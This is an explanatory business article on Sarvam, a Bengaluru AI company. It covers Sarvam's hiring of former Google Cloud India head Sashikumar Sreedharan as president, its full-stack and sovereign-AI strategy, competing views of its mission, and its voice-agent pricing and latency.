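# Sarvam's appointment of Sashikumar Sreedharan as president, and its bid to become a global AI business

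## The appointment and the company Sreedharan joined

Sarvam is an artificial-intelligence company in Bengaluru, India. It trains its own language, speech and vision models, specialising in Indian languages. It sells these models to companies and government bodies, and supplies the software and engineers needed to put them to use. Investors valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion in June 2026, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). On 9 November 2026 Sarvam announced that Sashikumar Sreedharan, who had run Google Cloud's business in India until October, had joined as President and Chief Business Officer. Sarvam had made its name by training models for India, and the appointment raised the question of whether it could also sell AI around the world.

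### The announcement

Sarvam announced the appointment in a blog post, and the Press Trust of India, the country's largest news agency, reported it the same day. Business Standard carried the agency's report as *Sarvam names Google Cloud India head Sashikumar Sreedharan as President* (2026). Sreedharan becomes president and chief business officer and joins the board of directors. A chief business officer is responsible for a company's revenue. "President" has no fixed meaning, but it usually refers to one of the most senior executives below the chief executive, who at Sarvam is co-founder Pratyush Kumar. The board seat gives Sreedharan a vote on matters such as fundraising, which a head of sales would not normally have.

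He is to run Sarvam's business with enterprises (large companies) and government. He is also to widen its work with digital-native companies (firms that started on the internet), developers who build products on Sarvam's models, and partners who resell or install the models. The blog post uses "lead" for the enterprise and government business and "expand" for the rest, which suggests that Sarvam sees the first as already operating and the rest as still to be built up.

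Sreedharan oversees five departments: marketing, finance, forward-deployed engineering, service delivery and commercial operations. Forward-deployed engineers work at a customer's site to build the system and fit it to the customer's needs. Service delivery keeps the system running once the customer depends on it, and commercial operations handles prices, contracts, forecasts and renewals. Finance is a surprising inclusion because in larger companies it more often reports to the chief executive, partly so that the people who bring in the revenue do not also count it. It is less unusual for one person to oversee both finance and revenue in a company three years old.

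Research and model training are not on the published list.

Sarvam also said that in its next phase it wants to deepen its research, develop products with global appeal and build an organisation that can work at a much larger scale. It said more than 100 enterprises and government institutions are building on its technology. It repeated a position central to its sales pitch, that a company should own its AI and keep the data, the models and the agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) in-house. Sreedharan's own statement was more about India than Sarvam. "India should be a maker of the intelligence the world runs on," he said.

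### Sreedharan's career and his exit from Google Cloud

Sreedharan has spent more than three decades in technology businesses, nearly all of it in commercial roles, as far as published accounts show. He comes from Kerala and studied at the Government College of Engineering in Thiruvananthapuram, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala native Sashikumar Sreedharan to lead Google Cloud's India operations* (2025). His earlier employers include the German business-software company SAP and the outsourcing firm Sutherland Global Services. CIO&Leader, a trade publication for heads of corporate IT, also lists the IT-services companies CSC and Happiest Minds Technologies.

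Sreedharan's most relevant jobs came later, at Microsoft India and Google Cloud. He was the managing director in charge of Microsoft India's enterprise business for more than five years. In September 2023 he moved to Google Cloud as chief operating officer for Asia Pacific, and in July 2025 he became its managing director for India. People Matters reported that he replaced Bikram Singh Bedi, who had led the Indian operation since 2021 and moved to a regional vice-presidency.

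He held the India post for about fifteen months. On 7 October 2026 Karan Bajwa, the president of Google Cloud Asia Pacific, wrote on LinkedIn that Sreedharan was leaving for "an external opportunity", which Bajwa did not name. Amit Kumar, until then the managing director for digital-native customers at Google Cloud India, became interim head, according to Rediff's *Amit Kumar Takes Helm As Google Cloud India MD Steps Down* (2026). Sarvam announced Sreedharan's appointment a month later. Bajwa also wrote that Google Cloud's momentum in India had never been stronger, but this is not good evidence of Sreedharan's sales record. An employer has every reason to sound confident in a farewell post, and fifteen months is a short time in a business where large contracts can take a year to sign. His longer stretch at Microsoft is better evidence that he can run a large commercial operation in India.

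### What the head of a national cloud business does

A cloud company rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The head of its business in one country is usually responsible for getting companies and ministries there to buy and use these services, rather than for designing them or setting engineering priorities. CIO&Leader summed up Sreedharan's remit at Google Cloud India as growth strategy, customer success and the "innovation roadmap" for the Indian market. Customer success is the department that gets customers to move real work onto the system after they sign a contract. Cloud customers mostly pay for what they use, so a contract is worth little until they start using the service.

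Sarvam has the same problem. It earns far more from a bank that runs its collections or customer service through a voice agent than from one that tries the agent on a few hundred calls. Moving from a trial to full service involves security reviews, legal negotiation, procurement rules and the slow work of connecting a new system to old ones. Large buyers also want paperwork, and Sarvam lists on its home page two security certifications, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, and compliance with India's data-protection law. Sreedharan's job at Microsoft and Google was to get institutions through this process.

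His experience with partners may prove just as valuable. Cloud companies sell much of their services through other firms, especially system integrators, which build and connect IT systems for large organisations. Sarvam has begun to do the same. Sarvam AI's *Introducing Sarvam Circle* sets out a partnership programme for cloud providers, hardware makers, system integrators, consultancies, software companies and investors. HCLTech and Thoughtworks joined to build systems for clients, IBM and HP to supply the underlying hardware and software, and Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, to list Sarvam's models on its marketplace. Such a programme needs rules on who owns which customer and who gets paid for what, and partners quickly lose interest when the rules are bad. Someone who has run a cloud company's Indian business has dealt with disputes over these rules from the supplier's side.

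Other parts of the job will be new, or at least harder. At Google Cloud he sold finished products, built by thousands of engineers elsewhere, under a name every buyer knew, and the parent company's enormous profits meant it could wait for the revenue. Sarvam's products are still changing, its engineers often have to finish them on the customer's premises, and he now has to run its finance department. Two of his three most recent posts covered India alone. In the third, a regional post at Google, he was chief operating officer, a role closer to running the organisation than to opening new markets. His record is therefore good evidence that he can sell AI to Indian institutions, but weaker evidence that he can sell it abroad.

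### The founders

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam AI in August 2023, according to the company. Some press accounts give July instead, including *Building for the billion* (Bera, 2025), a Financial Express article that also explains that *sarvam* is Sanskrit for "all". The legal entity is Axonwise Private Limited.

Raghavan trained as an electrical and computer engineer, earned a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and began his career in the semiconductor industry. He sold two companies to Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, according to Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024*. He then volunteered for nearly twelve years with the government authority that runs Aadhaar, India's biometric identity programme and the largest identity programme in the world. There he worked on the technology that matches fingerprints and irises to a person's record. SEMICON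 India's *Vivek Raghavan*, a speaker's biography, credits him with a key part in designing Aadhaar's technology platform and extending it across the country. That background helps explain why Sarvam talks so much about reaching a billion people, and why it treated government as a natural customer from early on.

Kumar came from research. He studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, took a doctorate in computer engineering, and worked at IBM and Microsoft and on the faculty of IIT Madras. He also co-founded AI4Bharat, an IIT Madras research lab that builds datasets and models for Indian languages, where Raghavan was chief mentor. Early in 2026, Business Today reported in a profile of the founders that Kumar led product development, research and overall strategy as chief executive.

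Both men know how to build technology for very large numbers of users, and Raghavan has built and sold companies. But neither biography includes several years leading a large sales organisation, which is experience Sreedharan brings to Sarvam.

### The full stack

Sarvam calls itself a full-stack company. The term comes from software engineering, where a stack is the set of layers that a working service rests on. In AI, a full-stack supplier provides every layer: computing infrastructure, models, the platform that runs them, finished applications and help with deployment.

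- Computing infrastructure is the chips, servers and power that models run on. Sarvam's part is what it calls a "token factory", a system for running models efficiently so that customers need not manage the machines themselves. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a piece of a word.)
- The models include reasoning models for text, speech-to-text and text-to-speech models, and vision models that read documents. Some are foundation models, meaning large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Sarvam stresses that it trains its reasoning models from scratch, where many companies start from a model that someone else has trained.
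- The platform connects models to a customer's data and systems, controls which employees can do what, and keeps a log of every action an agent takes. Customers can have Sarvam host it, or can run it on their own computers, including machines with no connection to the internet.
- Applications are finished products. Among them are voice agents that hold telephone conversations in Indian languages, and Indus Cowork, an office assistant that does research, analyses data and drafts presentations.
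- Deployment is the work of the forward-deployed engineers. Sarvam AI promises customers a dedicated engineer from the first day, who helps to design the workflow, connects it to existing systems and stays until it is live.

Sarvam AI has broadened what it means by "full-stack" as it has grown. When it announced its Series A, its first large round of venture funding, the term covered everything from research on training custom models to a platform where enterprises could write and deploy applications. By the time of the partner programme, it covered everything from hardware to applications, plus Sarvam's own delivery teams. The hardware and the delivery teams are both expensive additions, and Sreedharan is now responsible for the teams. Engineers embedded with one customer cannot serve another at the same time. If every new contract needs its own team, Sarvam's costs will rise almost as fast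 as its sales, as they do at a consultancy. Investors usually hope that a software company's costs will rise more slowly than that.

Sreedharan has already sold a full stack at Google, which designs its own AI chips, trains the Gemini models, runs them on its own cloud and sells applications built on them. He knows what a customer gains from buying all the layers together: fewer suppliers to manage and a single company responsible when something fails. He also knows the standard objection, that a customer who buys everything from one company finds it hard to leave. Sarvam addresses this on its home page, where it tells customers they can bring their own model and change vendors without rewriting their workflows. That promise may appeal to buyers, but it also makes it easier for them to drop Sarvam's models and keep only the platform.

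### Sovereign AI

Unlike Google, Sarvam is an Indian supplier, and it calls this advantage sovereignty. Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can run and govern without a foreign supplier's permission. Its appeal to a defence ministry or a central bank is clear, since a foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw a service, and a foreign government can order it to. Raghavan made the case in its most heated form on 17 November, eight days after the appointment, warning that dependence on foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", as Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported. The government uses similar language. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) argues that India needs models trained on its own languages and data.

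People disagree about how much of the supply chain has to be Indian before AI counts as sovereign. Sarvam AI describes its platform as "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India", but that cannot include the chips. A March feature on Sarvam in Business Today (2026) quotes a speaker who goes through the layers of the supply chain, concedes that India is not in the semiconductor race and will have to import, and guesses that this might change in about five years. The same speaker holds that sovereignty has to be built "across all these layers". By that standard, nobody in India, including Sarvam, has sovereign AI yet.

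Kumar has used a more practical test. In an announcement with IBM, he said that sovereign AI has to run inside the systems that governments and enterprises already depend on. The arrangement puts Sarvam's models on top of an American product, IBM's Sovereign Core. Under this test, control over the running system matters more than the nationality of every component.

Sarvam has announced an inference service that will also support open-weight models from other developers, several of them Chinese. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests, and a model has open weights when anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, reports that critics then asked whether Sarvam, which has had preferential access to AI chips from the Indian government, ought to build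 a business on foreign models. The paper treats the question as legitimate but directs most of its criticism at the policies that shaped Sarvam's choice.

The definition above gives a partial answer. A user can run a Chinese model on a server in Bengaluru without anyone's continuing permission, because its developer cannot switch it off. But the user has no say over the next version and cannot be sure that the developer will release one. A ministry that only wants its data to stay in the country may accept this, but one that wants India to be able to make such models itself will not. Sreedharan's sales staff will have to find out which of these each buyer wants.

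### The other senior hires of 2026

Sreedharan was the most senior of several people Sarvam recruited in the second half of its third year and the months after. In June, Rial Verma, previously head of legal at the software company Whatfix, became general counsel, according to Bar & Bench's *Rial Verma joins Sarvam AI as General Counsel*. In September, Disha Sanghvi, who had worked in journalism, financial technology and public relations, took charge of brand and communications, according to Free Press Journal's *Disha Sanghvi Joins Sarvam, Takes Charge Of Brand And Communications Strategy*.

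Devendra Singh Chaplot, a researcher, came between the two. He had worked at Facebook AI Research, the French developer Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab and, most recently, Elon Musk's xAI. He joined Sarvam as an adviser, according to the company's statement and his own, both quoted in Majumdar's *Former xAI Engineer Devendra Singh Chaplot Joins Sarvam AI as Adviser* (2026). Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* (2026) presented this as a hire that strengthened the research team. An adviser can be very useful to a laboratory planning its next training run, but "hire" is too strong a word because the title does not imply a full-time post or a team to manage.

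The people who took up executive or staff posts in these announcements were hired for law, communications and business, and the one well-known researcher joined as an adviser. Four appointments are weak evidence of a pattern, especially since newspapers are far more likely to report the arrival of a president or a general counsel than that of a dozen engineers who train models. A company that has just raised a large sum and signed up many institutions also needs a lawyer and a head of sales, whatever its research plans.

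### Business Today's reading

The day after the announcement, the Indian business magazine Business Today asked in a headline whether "India's AI challenger" can become a global full-stack player. The article, *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026), describes the appointment in its summary as a sign of a shift in Sarvam's priorities, and says the bigger test is turning the company's research capabilities into a sustainable global business.

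Sarvam did not describe a shift. It put deeper research first in its account of the next phase, and it had published a research release, Sarvam Prism, six days before the appointment. Its interest in selling to enterprises also predates November 2026. In its Series A announcement, Sarvam already described building specialised models with Indian companies on their own data, and it says on its website that the real value of its research will come from everyday use. The appointment did make one executive, with a long commercial record and a vote on the board, responsible for all sales. That fits the magazine's reading, but it fits equally well with a company that intends to keep spending as much on research and has concluded that it needs more revenue to pay for it. How Sarvam divides its money and staff over the next year or two would be far better evidence than a job title.

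The magazine's test also has two parts, and a company can meet either one without the other. A business is sustainable when its customers pay enough to cover its costs, which Sarvam could in principle achieve by selling only in India. It is global when a good share of its customers are abroad, and plenty of technology companies have reached that point while losing money.

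## Three views of what Sarvam should become

In its test, Business Today assumes that Sarvam should become a global business. Raghavan describes the company mainly as a way to give India its own AI capability. Some outside commentators think Sarvam has taken on more than one company can do, or that India should focus on applications and leave the race for bigger models to others. Kumar has argued for both the global business and the national capability, sometimes in the same statement.

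### A global full-stack business

The case for going global comes mostly from the people who run or finance Sarvam's commercial side. None of them has set it out as an argument, but their statements fit together like this:

1. Companies and governments want to keep their data, their models and their agents, along with the value these create.
2. A customer who rents a model from a large AI company cannot keep all of that.
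3. A supplier that builds every layer can hand over a whole system for the customer to run.
4. Sarvam builds every layer, and has learned in India to do it cheaply.

Conclusion: Sarvam should sell to customers everywhere, since the wish to own one's AI is not peculiar to India.

Sarvam calls what the customer keeps "value loops". In HCLTech's *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B* (2026), the announcement of the June funding round, Sarvam says it is building AI in which the value loops of data, models and agents stay "within a country or company". It does not define "value loops", but the term probably refers to the cycle in which people use a system, their use produces data, and the data make the system better.

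Kumar's statement in the same announcement starts with India, where he sees a very large opportunity for AI that works at the country's scale. He says this requires models that understand Indian voices, read Indian documents and cost little enough for every enterprise and government. Sarvam, he says, is "building on this template" to develop a full-stack offering that enterprises can own and operate themselves. On this account, India is where Sarvam can prove its products, because a voice agent that covers its costs at Indian prices should be competitive almost anywhere.

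Kumar did not mention foreign customers there. C Vijayakumar came closer. He is chief executive of HCLTech, the Indian IT-services company that led the round with $150 million. He wants a "globally competitive AI ecosystem" in India, and expects to combine Sarvam's research with HCLTech's presence abroad in one platform for enterprises and governments. Sreedharan went furthest when he spoke of India making the intelligence the world runs on. But the ambition is older. In December 2023 the venture-capital firm Peak XV, explaining its investment in Sarvam, predicted that India would help to develop a software stack "used by the world", from chips and compilers to tools for developers.

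The words "or company" matter to this view because they extend sovereignty beyond countries. On this view, a bank in Frankfurt can own an AI system that engineers from Bengaluru built, provided the bank runs the system and Sarvam cannot switch it off. If only countries could have sovereignty, an Indian supplier would have an obvious pitch in India but an awkward one everywhere else, where it is as foreign as Google.

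The claim that customers who rent cannot keep what they care about needs the most support. Kumar's argument for it is partly legal. Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026) reports a speech in which he called for data centres and token factories outside the reach of the US Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, so that companies have better control over their data. That is a good argument to make to an Indian bank. But for the bank in Frankfurt, a data centre in India is also under foreign jurisdiction, so Sarvam would have to sell it software to run on its own machines. The bank could instead download an open-weight model and pay an integrator to install it, without using Sarvam or an American cloud. Compared with that option, Sarvam offers convenience and a single company to call when something breaks, which customers do pay for but which is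 a more ordinary product than sovereignty.

### A national capability

Raghavan measures success differently. When Outlook Business asked him at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 what milestone would satisfy him, he said it was "not a financial milestone." He said Sarvam will have succeeded when every last citizen can get any service or product through a simple interface and have it actually delivered.

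Raghavan's model for this is UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, which lets people in India send money instantly between bank accounts. He thinks it works better than similar systems in many other countries, while most other things in India are still hard to do. UPI and Aadhaar are the best-known parts of what India calls its digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that banks, companies and government agencies can all build on. Raghavan worked on that infrastructure as a volunteer. He told Outlook Business that this time the founders had decided a company was the right way to reach the goal, but that reaching the goal matters more than the company. In principle, then, he could judge Sarvam a failure even if its investors were very pleased.

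Kumar has said similar things. In March, Business Today reported that Sarvam avoided measuring its progress by revenue or valuation, and quoted Kumar saying that a "deep-tech journey" meant setting technical goals rather than financial ones. He recalled Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested in Sarvam, telling him that he spent most of his time on technology, not finance. Kumar said Sarvam's core measure was how much of the knowledge needed to build a globally competitive language model it could develop in-house.

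Put as an argument, the national view runs roughly as follows:

1. Most Indians will benefit from AI only if it works by voice, in their own language, at a very low price.
2. India's economy and public services will come to depend on AI.
3. A country that only rents AI can lose it, or see the terms change, and in the meantime its users help to improve someone else's models.
4. The only lasting protection is to have people at home who know how to build the models.

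Conclusion: India needs at least one organisation that can do this, and Sarvam should be that organisation before it is anything else.

To support the first premise, Raghavan cites a figure that almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Business Standard reported this from his November speech at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, where he also explained the phrase "digital colony". He said that India exported cotton and imported cloth a century ago, and that now "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." The comparison describes dependence well, but it is weaker on compulsion, because colonial rule set the terms of the cotton trade, whereas Indians who use ChatGPT choose it because they find it useful. A national supplier has to win those users over, and being Indian may not be enough to do that.

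Kumar made his case for ownership in June, after a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. A country that owns its model can keep using it after such an order. Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026), which takes its headline from Kumar, quotes him calling the ban "a good instigation" for more people to see the need for sovereignty.

Kumar's measure of in-house knowledge goes further. A team that trained a model can train its successor, while someone who only downloaded the weights depends on the developer for the next version. In March Kumar said that 30 to 40 people were working on Sarvam's models, with about 15 in the core group building the language models. A team that small is cheap to maintain but also fragile, because a foreign laboratory could quickly hire away much of it.

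Raghavan's measure and Kumar's can lead to different conclusions. If a farmer sorts out a late subsidy payment by talking to an assistant in Marathi, Raghavan's last citizen has been served, whoever trained the model. That assistant could plausibly be foreign, since many Indians already use foreign ones. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) cites estimates of 330 million monthly users for ChatGPT in May and 229 million for Google's Gemini. If the only aim were to serve everyone, India might achieve it fastest by helping the foreign companies improve their Marathi. The case for Sarvam as a national project therefore depends on ownership, and on how likely one thinks it is that a foreign supplier will be cut off or will abuse its position.

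### Where the two aims conflict

At present, Sarvam's global and national aims are compatible. Raghavan told Business Today that the most immediate revenue would come from government and from insurers, banks, telecoms operators and consumer goods makers, which reach the public through huge workforces that mostly work in regional languages. When an insurer pays for a voice agent that speaks Marathi, its customers get better service in Marathi. According to the June funding announcement, Sarvam's voice agents had gathered data from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry. It is hard to say whether that work is a government contract or a national mission, and Sarvam does not need to choose between the two.

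Sarvam will have to choose between these views when its next customer is abroad. Languages are the clearest example. Its models already cover the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, but they may still fail to understand a farmer who speaks a dialect of one of them on a bad line. Business Standard puts the number of dialects at 6,000. Recording and transcribing speech costs much the same whether the speakers are rich or poor, so a sales team with a revenue target would spend the money on Arabic or Indonesian well before the four-hundredth dialect, even though Raghavan's standard of serving the last citizen requires that dialect.

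The same goes for researchers' time, because fifteen people cannot give both large and small models their full attention. Business Standard reported in November that Sarvam plans to launch a trillion-parameter model soon, for coding, cybersecurity and scientific work that small models cannot do. That model fits both views, because companies pay for coding tools and a government wants its own cybersecurity. But in March Raghavan had argued that smaller, more efficient models would matter more as electricity became the limit, and hundreds of millions of Indians still use feature phones.

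Sarvam also faces a conflict over data, which it has not discussed much in public. Raghavan complains that Indian users' queries to foreign AI companies leave the country and make foreign models better. Sarvam promises its customers that their data and the value it creates will stay with them. If it keeps that promise strictly, it gives up the feedback that Raghavan says helps its rivals improve. If it uses foreign customers' data to improve its own models, it does to other countries what he objects to foreign companies doing to India. Customers can agree to share data for a lower price, but Sarvam would then keep some of the value and would have to change what it promises them.

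The Indian government has some claim to be heard on what Sarvam should become, because it has subsidised the company's computing. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government was also set to acquire a small shareholding tied to that subsidy. That stake would be too small to decide a shareholder vote, and the subsidised chips and public contracts give the government more leverage. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that a company that takes public support must answer for the capabilities it was supposed to develop.

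Supporters of the global business can fairly reply that foreign sales could pay for the national mission. Raghavan accepts that Sarvam's ambitions will need sustained funding, and the home market is small. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, one of Sarvam's investors, told Business Today that Indian enterprises spend perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, and low hundreds of millions at best. He thinks the potential market runs to tens of billions, but a laboratory has to pay for its next training run before then. A profitable contract in Dubai might therefore pay for speech recognition in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. This would work only if the foreign business made a profit and someone inside the company insisted on spending it at home. Sreedharan is responsible for revenue, and the announcement of his appointment did not say who is responsible for the national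 mission.

### Three games with different rules

*Why aren’t Reliance, Tata, Infosys using Sarvam yet?* (2026), an opinion article in ThePrint by Vasu Eda, argues that Sarvam is playing three games at once and that their rules contradict each other. Eda, who writes on skills and innovation in India, thinks this problem is more fundamental than a conflict between two aims. The article appeared five days after the American order.

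One game is frontier research, where Sarvam must build models that compete with the world's best on technical benchmarks. Another is sovereign infrastructure, where government and public institutions depend on Sarvam to serve the whole population, so reliability, security and close integration with official systems come first. The third is to be a commercial start-up, which needs competitive prices, good documentation, a sales force and a willingness to keep changing the product as customers react. Eda thinks each game is winnable, but that no organisation has won all three at once. OpenAI does research and sells products, but it isn't any country's sovereign infrastructure. Aadhaar was infrastructure and never a start-up, and the IITs do research but stay out of the market.

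Eda concludes that Sarvam is in an "institutional trap" and blames the people who celebrated a sovereign model without arranging for anyone to use it. The article is friendly to Sarvam. Most of it is an appeal to India's large companies, with four tests of whether they are serious about buying.

It also describes a problem for anyone who hopes that Sarvam will be a UPI for AI. Eda says UPI worked because every bank had to connect to it, and Aadhaar worked because everyone who received benefits had to enrol. But nobody has to use Sarvam. China addressed the problem of adoption by setting a target of 70% for AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027, while more than thirty manufacturers put servers running DeepSeek's models into Chinese companies and public bodies. Eda does not want India to copy a system with those authoritarian drawbacks, so Sarvam would have to persuade people to use it.

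Some of the rules contradict each other, and more money would not resolve those conflicts. A welfare office wants a system that behaves the same way next year as it does today, whereas a start-up may want to replace the model next month. A price that a billion people can afford is a poor price for a company trying to finance research. Other clashes in Eda's account are competing demands on a limited budget, which more money would ease. For example, research needs chips for training and infrastructure needs them for inference, and a company with enough chips can do both.

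The claim that nobody has won all three games is harder to defend. Three examples cannot establish it, and companies have been selling large language models for only a few years, so a winner has had little time to appear. Outside AI, AT&T is a good counter-example. For much of the twentieth century it ran most of the American telephone network, made steady profits and paid for Bell Labs, whose researchers invented the transistor. Google is a partial counter-example. It trains frontier models, earns enormous profits and sells cloud services to governments, though few of those governments would call it sovereign.

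These cases are only partly encouraging for Sarvam. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and Google had a hugely profitable search business before it trained anything like Gemini, so both could afford research from income they already had. Sarvam's revenue in FY26, the financial year that ended in March 2026, was ₹45.1 crore by Dhruvaraj's account, or a little under $5 million. Eda's claim is probably false as history, but a weaker version holds. Organisations that manage all three tend to start with a large and secure income, and Sarvam has to find one while attempting all three.

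Sarvam might also succeed without leading in research. Jaspreet Bindra, the founder of the advisory firm AI & Beyond, told Business Today that the achievement was for India to have a sovereign capability "of whatever scale", and warned against comparing Sarvam's models with GPT-4 or Gemini on size. By that standard, Sarvam only has to keep doing research, which costs far less than leading the field. Customers may demand more, since Mohapatra says that large Indian companies put suppliers through technical trials against the big cloud providers, and that Sarvam gets no "default wins" there.

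### Nilekani's case for applications

Another option is to drop the most expensive work, which is competing to build the largest models. Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of the IT-services company Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, is the best-known advocate of India putting its effort into using AI instead. IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) reports the argument he made at a policy forum in Delhi on 6 August. He said Western companies concentrate on infrastructure, meaning larger models, more chips and more data centres. He argued that infrastructure eventually becomes a commodity, sold by many suppliers at falling prices, and that the value then moves to applications. In his view, India can become the "AI use-case capital of the world" because it has already built digital systems for its entire population. He named farming, health and education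 as places to start.

In June, Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasted this position with Raghavan's warning of "technological colonisation", and concluded that the American restriction had strengthened Raghavan's side. Nilekani does not seem to have been persuaded. He restated his view in August, and again on 13 October at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, where he said that India would lead in how AI is "diffused and delivered", according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026). In the October speech he also said that AI is not a winner-take-all technology, that there will be a huge number of players and many more chips, and that "You cannot bottle this technology." This could serve as a reply to Raghavan's warning, because if Nilekani is right, a country that loses one supplier can turn to another.

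That answer is fairly strong for ordinary work. A voice agent that reminds people to renew their insurance does not need the best model, and several companies can supply one that is good enough. The answer is weaker for cybersecurity or defence, where the second-best model may be useless and the best models are the ones a government would restrict. Falling prices also don't guarantee supply, which is why countries keep reserves even of a commodity like wheat.

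Everyone in this argument has an interest in it, including Nilekani. Infosys earns its revenue by fitting technology to clients' needs, and in the same October speech he said that demand for companies like it was growing. Raghavan and Kumar say that India needs sovereign AI, which they sell.

Nilekani wants products that look much like what Sarvam sells. He stresses Indian languages and voice, and so does Raghavan, who lists four conditions for adoption in India: Indian languages, voice first, low data costs and design for scale. They differ over who should train the underlying model. If Sarvam followed Nilekani's approach, it could keep its voice agents, platform and engineers, use whichever model was cheapest and best, and save the cost of training. Its Token Factory already sells access to other developers' models alongside its own. But Sarvam would lose the in-house knowledge that Kumar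 treats as the whole point, and would have less to set it apart from other companies building on the same models. Bindra takes a position in between. He wants Indian companies to build a huge number of applications on Indian models and sell them at home and abroad.

Companies building foundation models accounted for about 83% of the computing subsidies that the government's IndiaAI Mission had committed by early October, and researchers and students for 0.8%, according to an analysis by ThePrint that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite. Someone who agreed with Nilekani would want much of that money to go to people building applications.

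### What a commercial president can fix

Eda asked which game Sarvam is mainly playing, who is responsible for winning it, and what part private companies should play. Sreedharan's appointment settles the second question for one of the games, because he is now responsible for sales, pricing and contracts, and has done that work before. It also helps with sovereign infrastructure, because he runs the government business and the service-delivery teams, and a ministry judges its infrastructure largely by whether it keeps working and whether someone responds when the ministry needs help.

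Mohapatra says some contracts go to the lowest price, some to the best performance or the best-designed solution, and sometimes relationships matter. Sreedharan seems to have limited influence over these factors. He brings relationships from Microsoft and Google, and the engineers who design the solutions report to him. He can cut prices, but only down to what the models cost to run, and performance depends on the researchers. He also arrives too late for some of the biggest decisions because, as Eda points out, Tata and Reliance have already made their main AI commitments to OpenAI and Meta. A company can still use more than one supplier.

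An appointment like this could make the conflict worse. With both finance and revenue under him, Sreedharan will have good reasons to ask why scarce chips are training a model that no customer has ordered, and someone should ask that. Whether the conflict does any harm depends on how Kumar, the chief executive, settles it, and on whether he still prefers technical goals to financial ones now that he has a large funding round to justify. Most large technology companies have similar disputes between research and sales, but they usually have more chips to allocate.

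### Five questions

The disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

- Will enough customers pay? The global business depends on it. So does Eda's hope for Sarvam, since Eda doubts that government contracts alone can keep it alive.
- Are Sarvam's models good enough, and cheap enough, to justify training them? If other developers' models do the same work in Indian languages for less, Nilekani's advice looks better.
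- Can Sarvam raise the money and computing power to do research, run public services and build a sales organisation all at once? Those who think it has taken on too much expect it to run short.
- How much is control worth? Raghavan and Kumar think a country should pay for it before it needs it. A company choosing a supplier may value it at very little until the day a foreign service stops.
- Can Sarvam sell outside India? Raghavan's measure of success doesn't require a single foreign customer. Sreedharan's does.

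## Whether enough customers will pay

Sarvam has published far more about how much customers use its products than about what they pay. Its price list gives a rough idea of how much revenue a given amount of use should bring in.

### Products and prices

Developers pay by usage to access Sarvam's individual models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Transcribing speech costs ₹0.49 a minute and reading a scanned page costs ₹0.50, according to Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, while dubbing a video costs ₹40 a minute for each language. Monthly plans from ₹9,999 to ₹199,999 (about $106 to $2,100) lower some of these prices. Large organisations negotiate their own prices, so the listed prices are probably the most a bank or ministry would pay for the same work.

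Voice Agents, formerly Samvaad, is the finished Sarvam product that matters most to whether enough customers will pay. Sarvam AI's *Voice Agents overview* lists 11 Indian languages and English, and prices from ₹3 a minute. Companies use the agents to chase late loan payments, remind people of appointments, answer customers' questions and sell things.

### One call through a voice agent

Suppose a borrower phones a lender and asks, in Marathi, when the next loan instalment is due. The software goes through five steps before the borrower hears an answer.

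1. **Noticing that the caller has finished.** The usual sign is silence. The example code in Sarvam AI's *Build a Voice Agent using Vobiz* waits for 700 milliseconds of it. A shorter wait makes the agent quicker, but it will cut off people who pause in mid-sentence.
2. **Speech recognition.** A model turns the audio into text, and can do much of this while the caller is still talking. In tests that Sarvam describes in Sarvam AI's *Pipecat Production Guide*, a handbook for developers who assemble their own agents, the caller's turn ended 1.85 seconds after the caller stopped speaking. Setting the required silence to half a second brought this down to 1.31 seconds.
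3. **The language model.** It takes in the transcript, its instructions and the conversation so far, and produces either a reply or a request for information. Sarvam's main model normally generates a stretch of reasoning before it answers. With that switched on, the first spoken word of a reply to a short question took 8.9 seconds to arrive, and with it off, 0.3 seconds. Nobody will wait nine seconds on the phone, so callers get the model's quick answers.
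4. **The lookup.** The model asks for the borrower's account, another program fetches the due date from the lender's systems, and the model runs again to put the date into a sentence. How long this takes depends mostly on the lender's own computers. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) names such lookups as a cause of sudden delays, on top of those that occur in every turn.
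5. **Speech synthesis.** A last model turns the text into a voice. It returns its first audio in under 250 milliseconds, according to Sarvam AI's *Text to speech*. The software sends the reply one sentence at a time, so the borrower can hear the first while the model is still writing the second.

Adding up the better figures, which come from separate tests, gives roughly 1.9 seconds of silence before the answer starts, plus the lookup. That is much longer than the standard Sarvam sets in *Run-time*, where each turn has to finish in well under a second to feel natural, and than the delay of under 500 milliseconds it advertises for its finished product. Part of the gap may be a real difference in speed, because Sarvam runs all of that product's models side by side, while a developer's own version has to send data back and forth. But the advertised figure may also start from the moment the software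 detects that the caller has finished, since the last three steps without a lookup come to about half a second.

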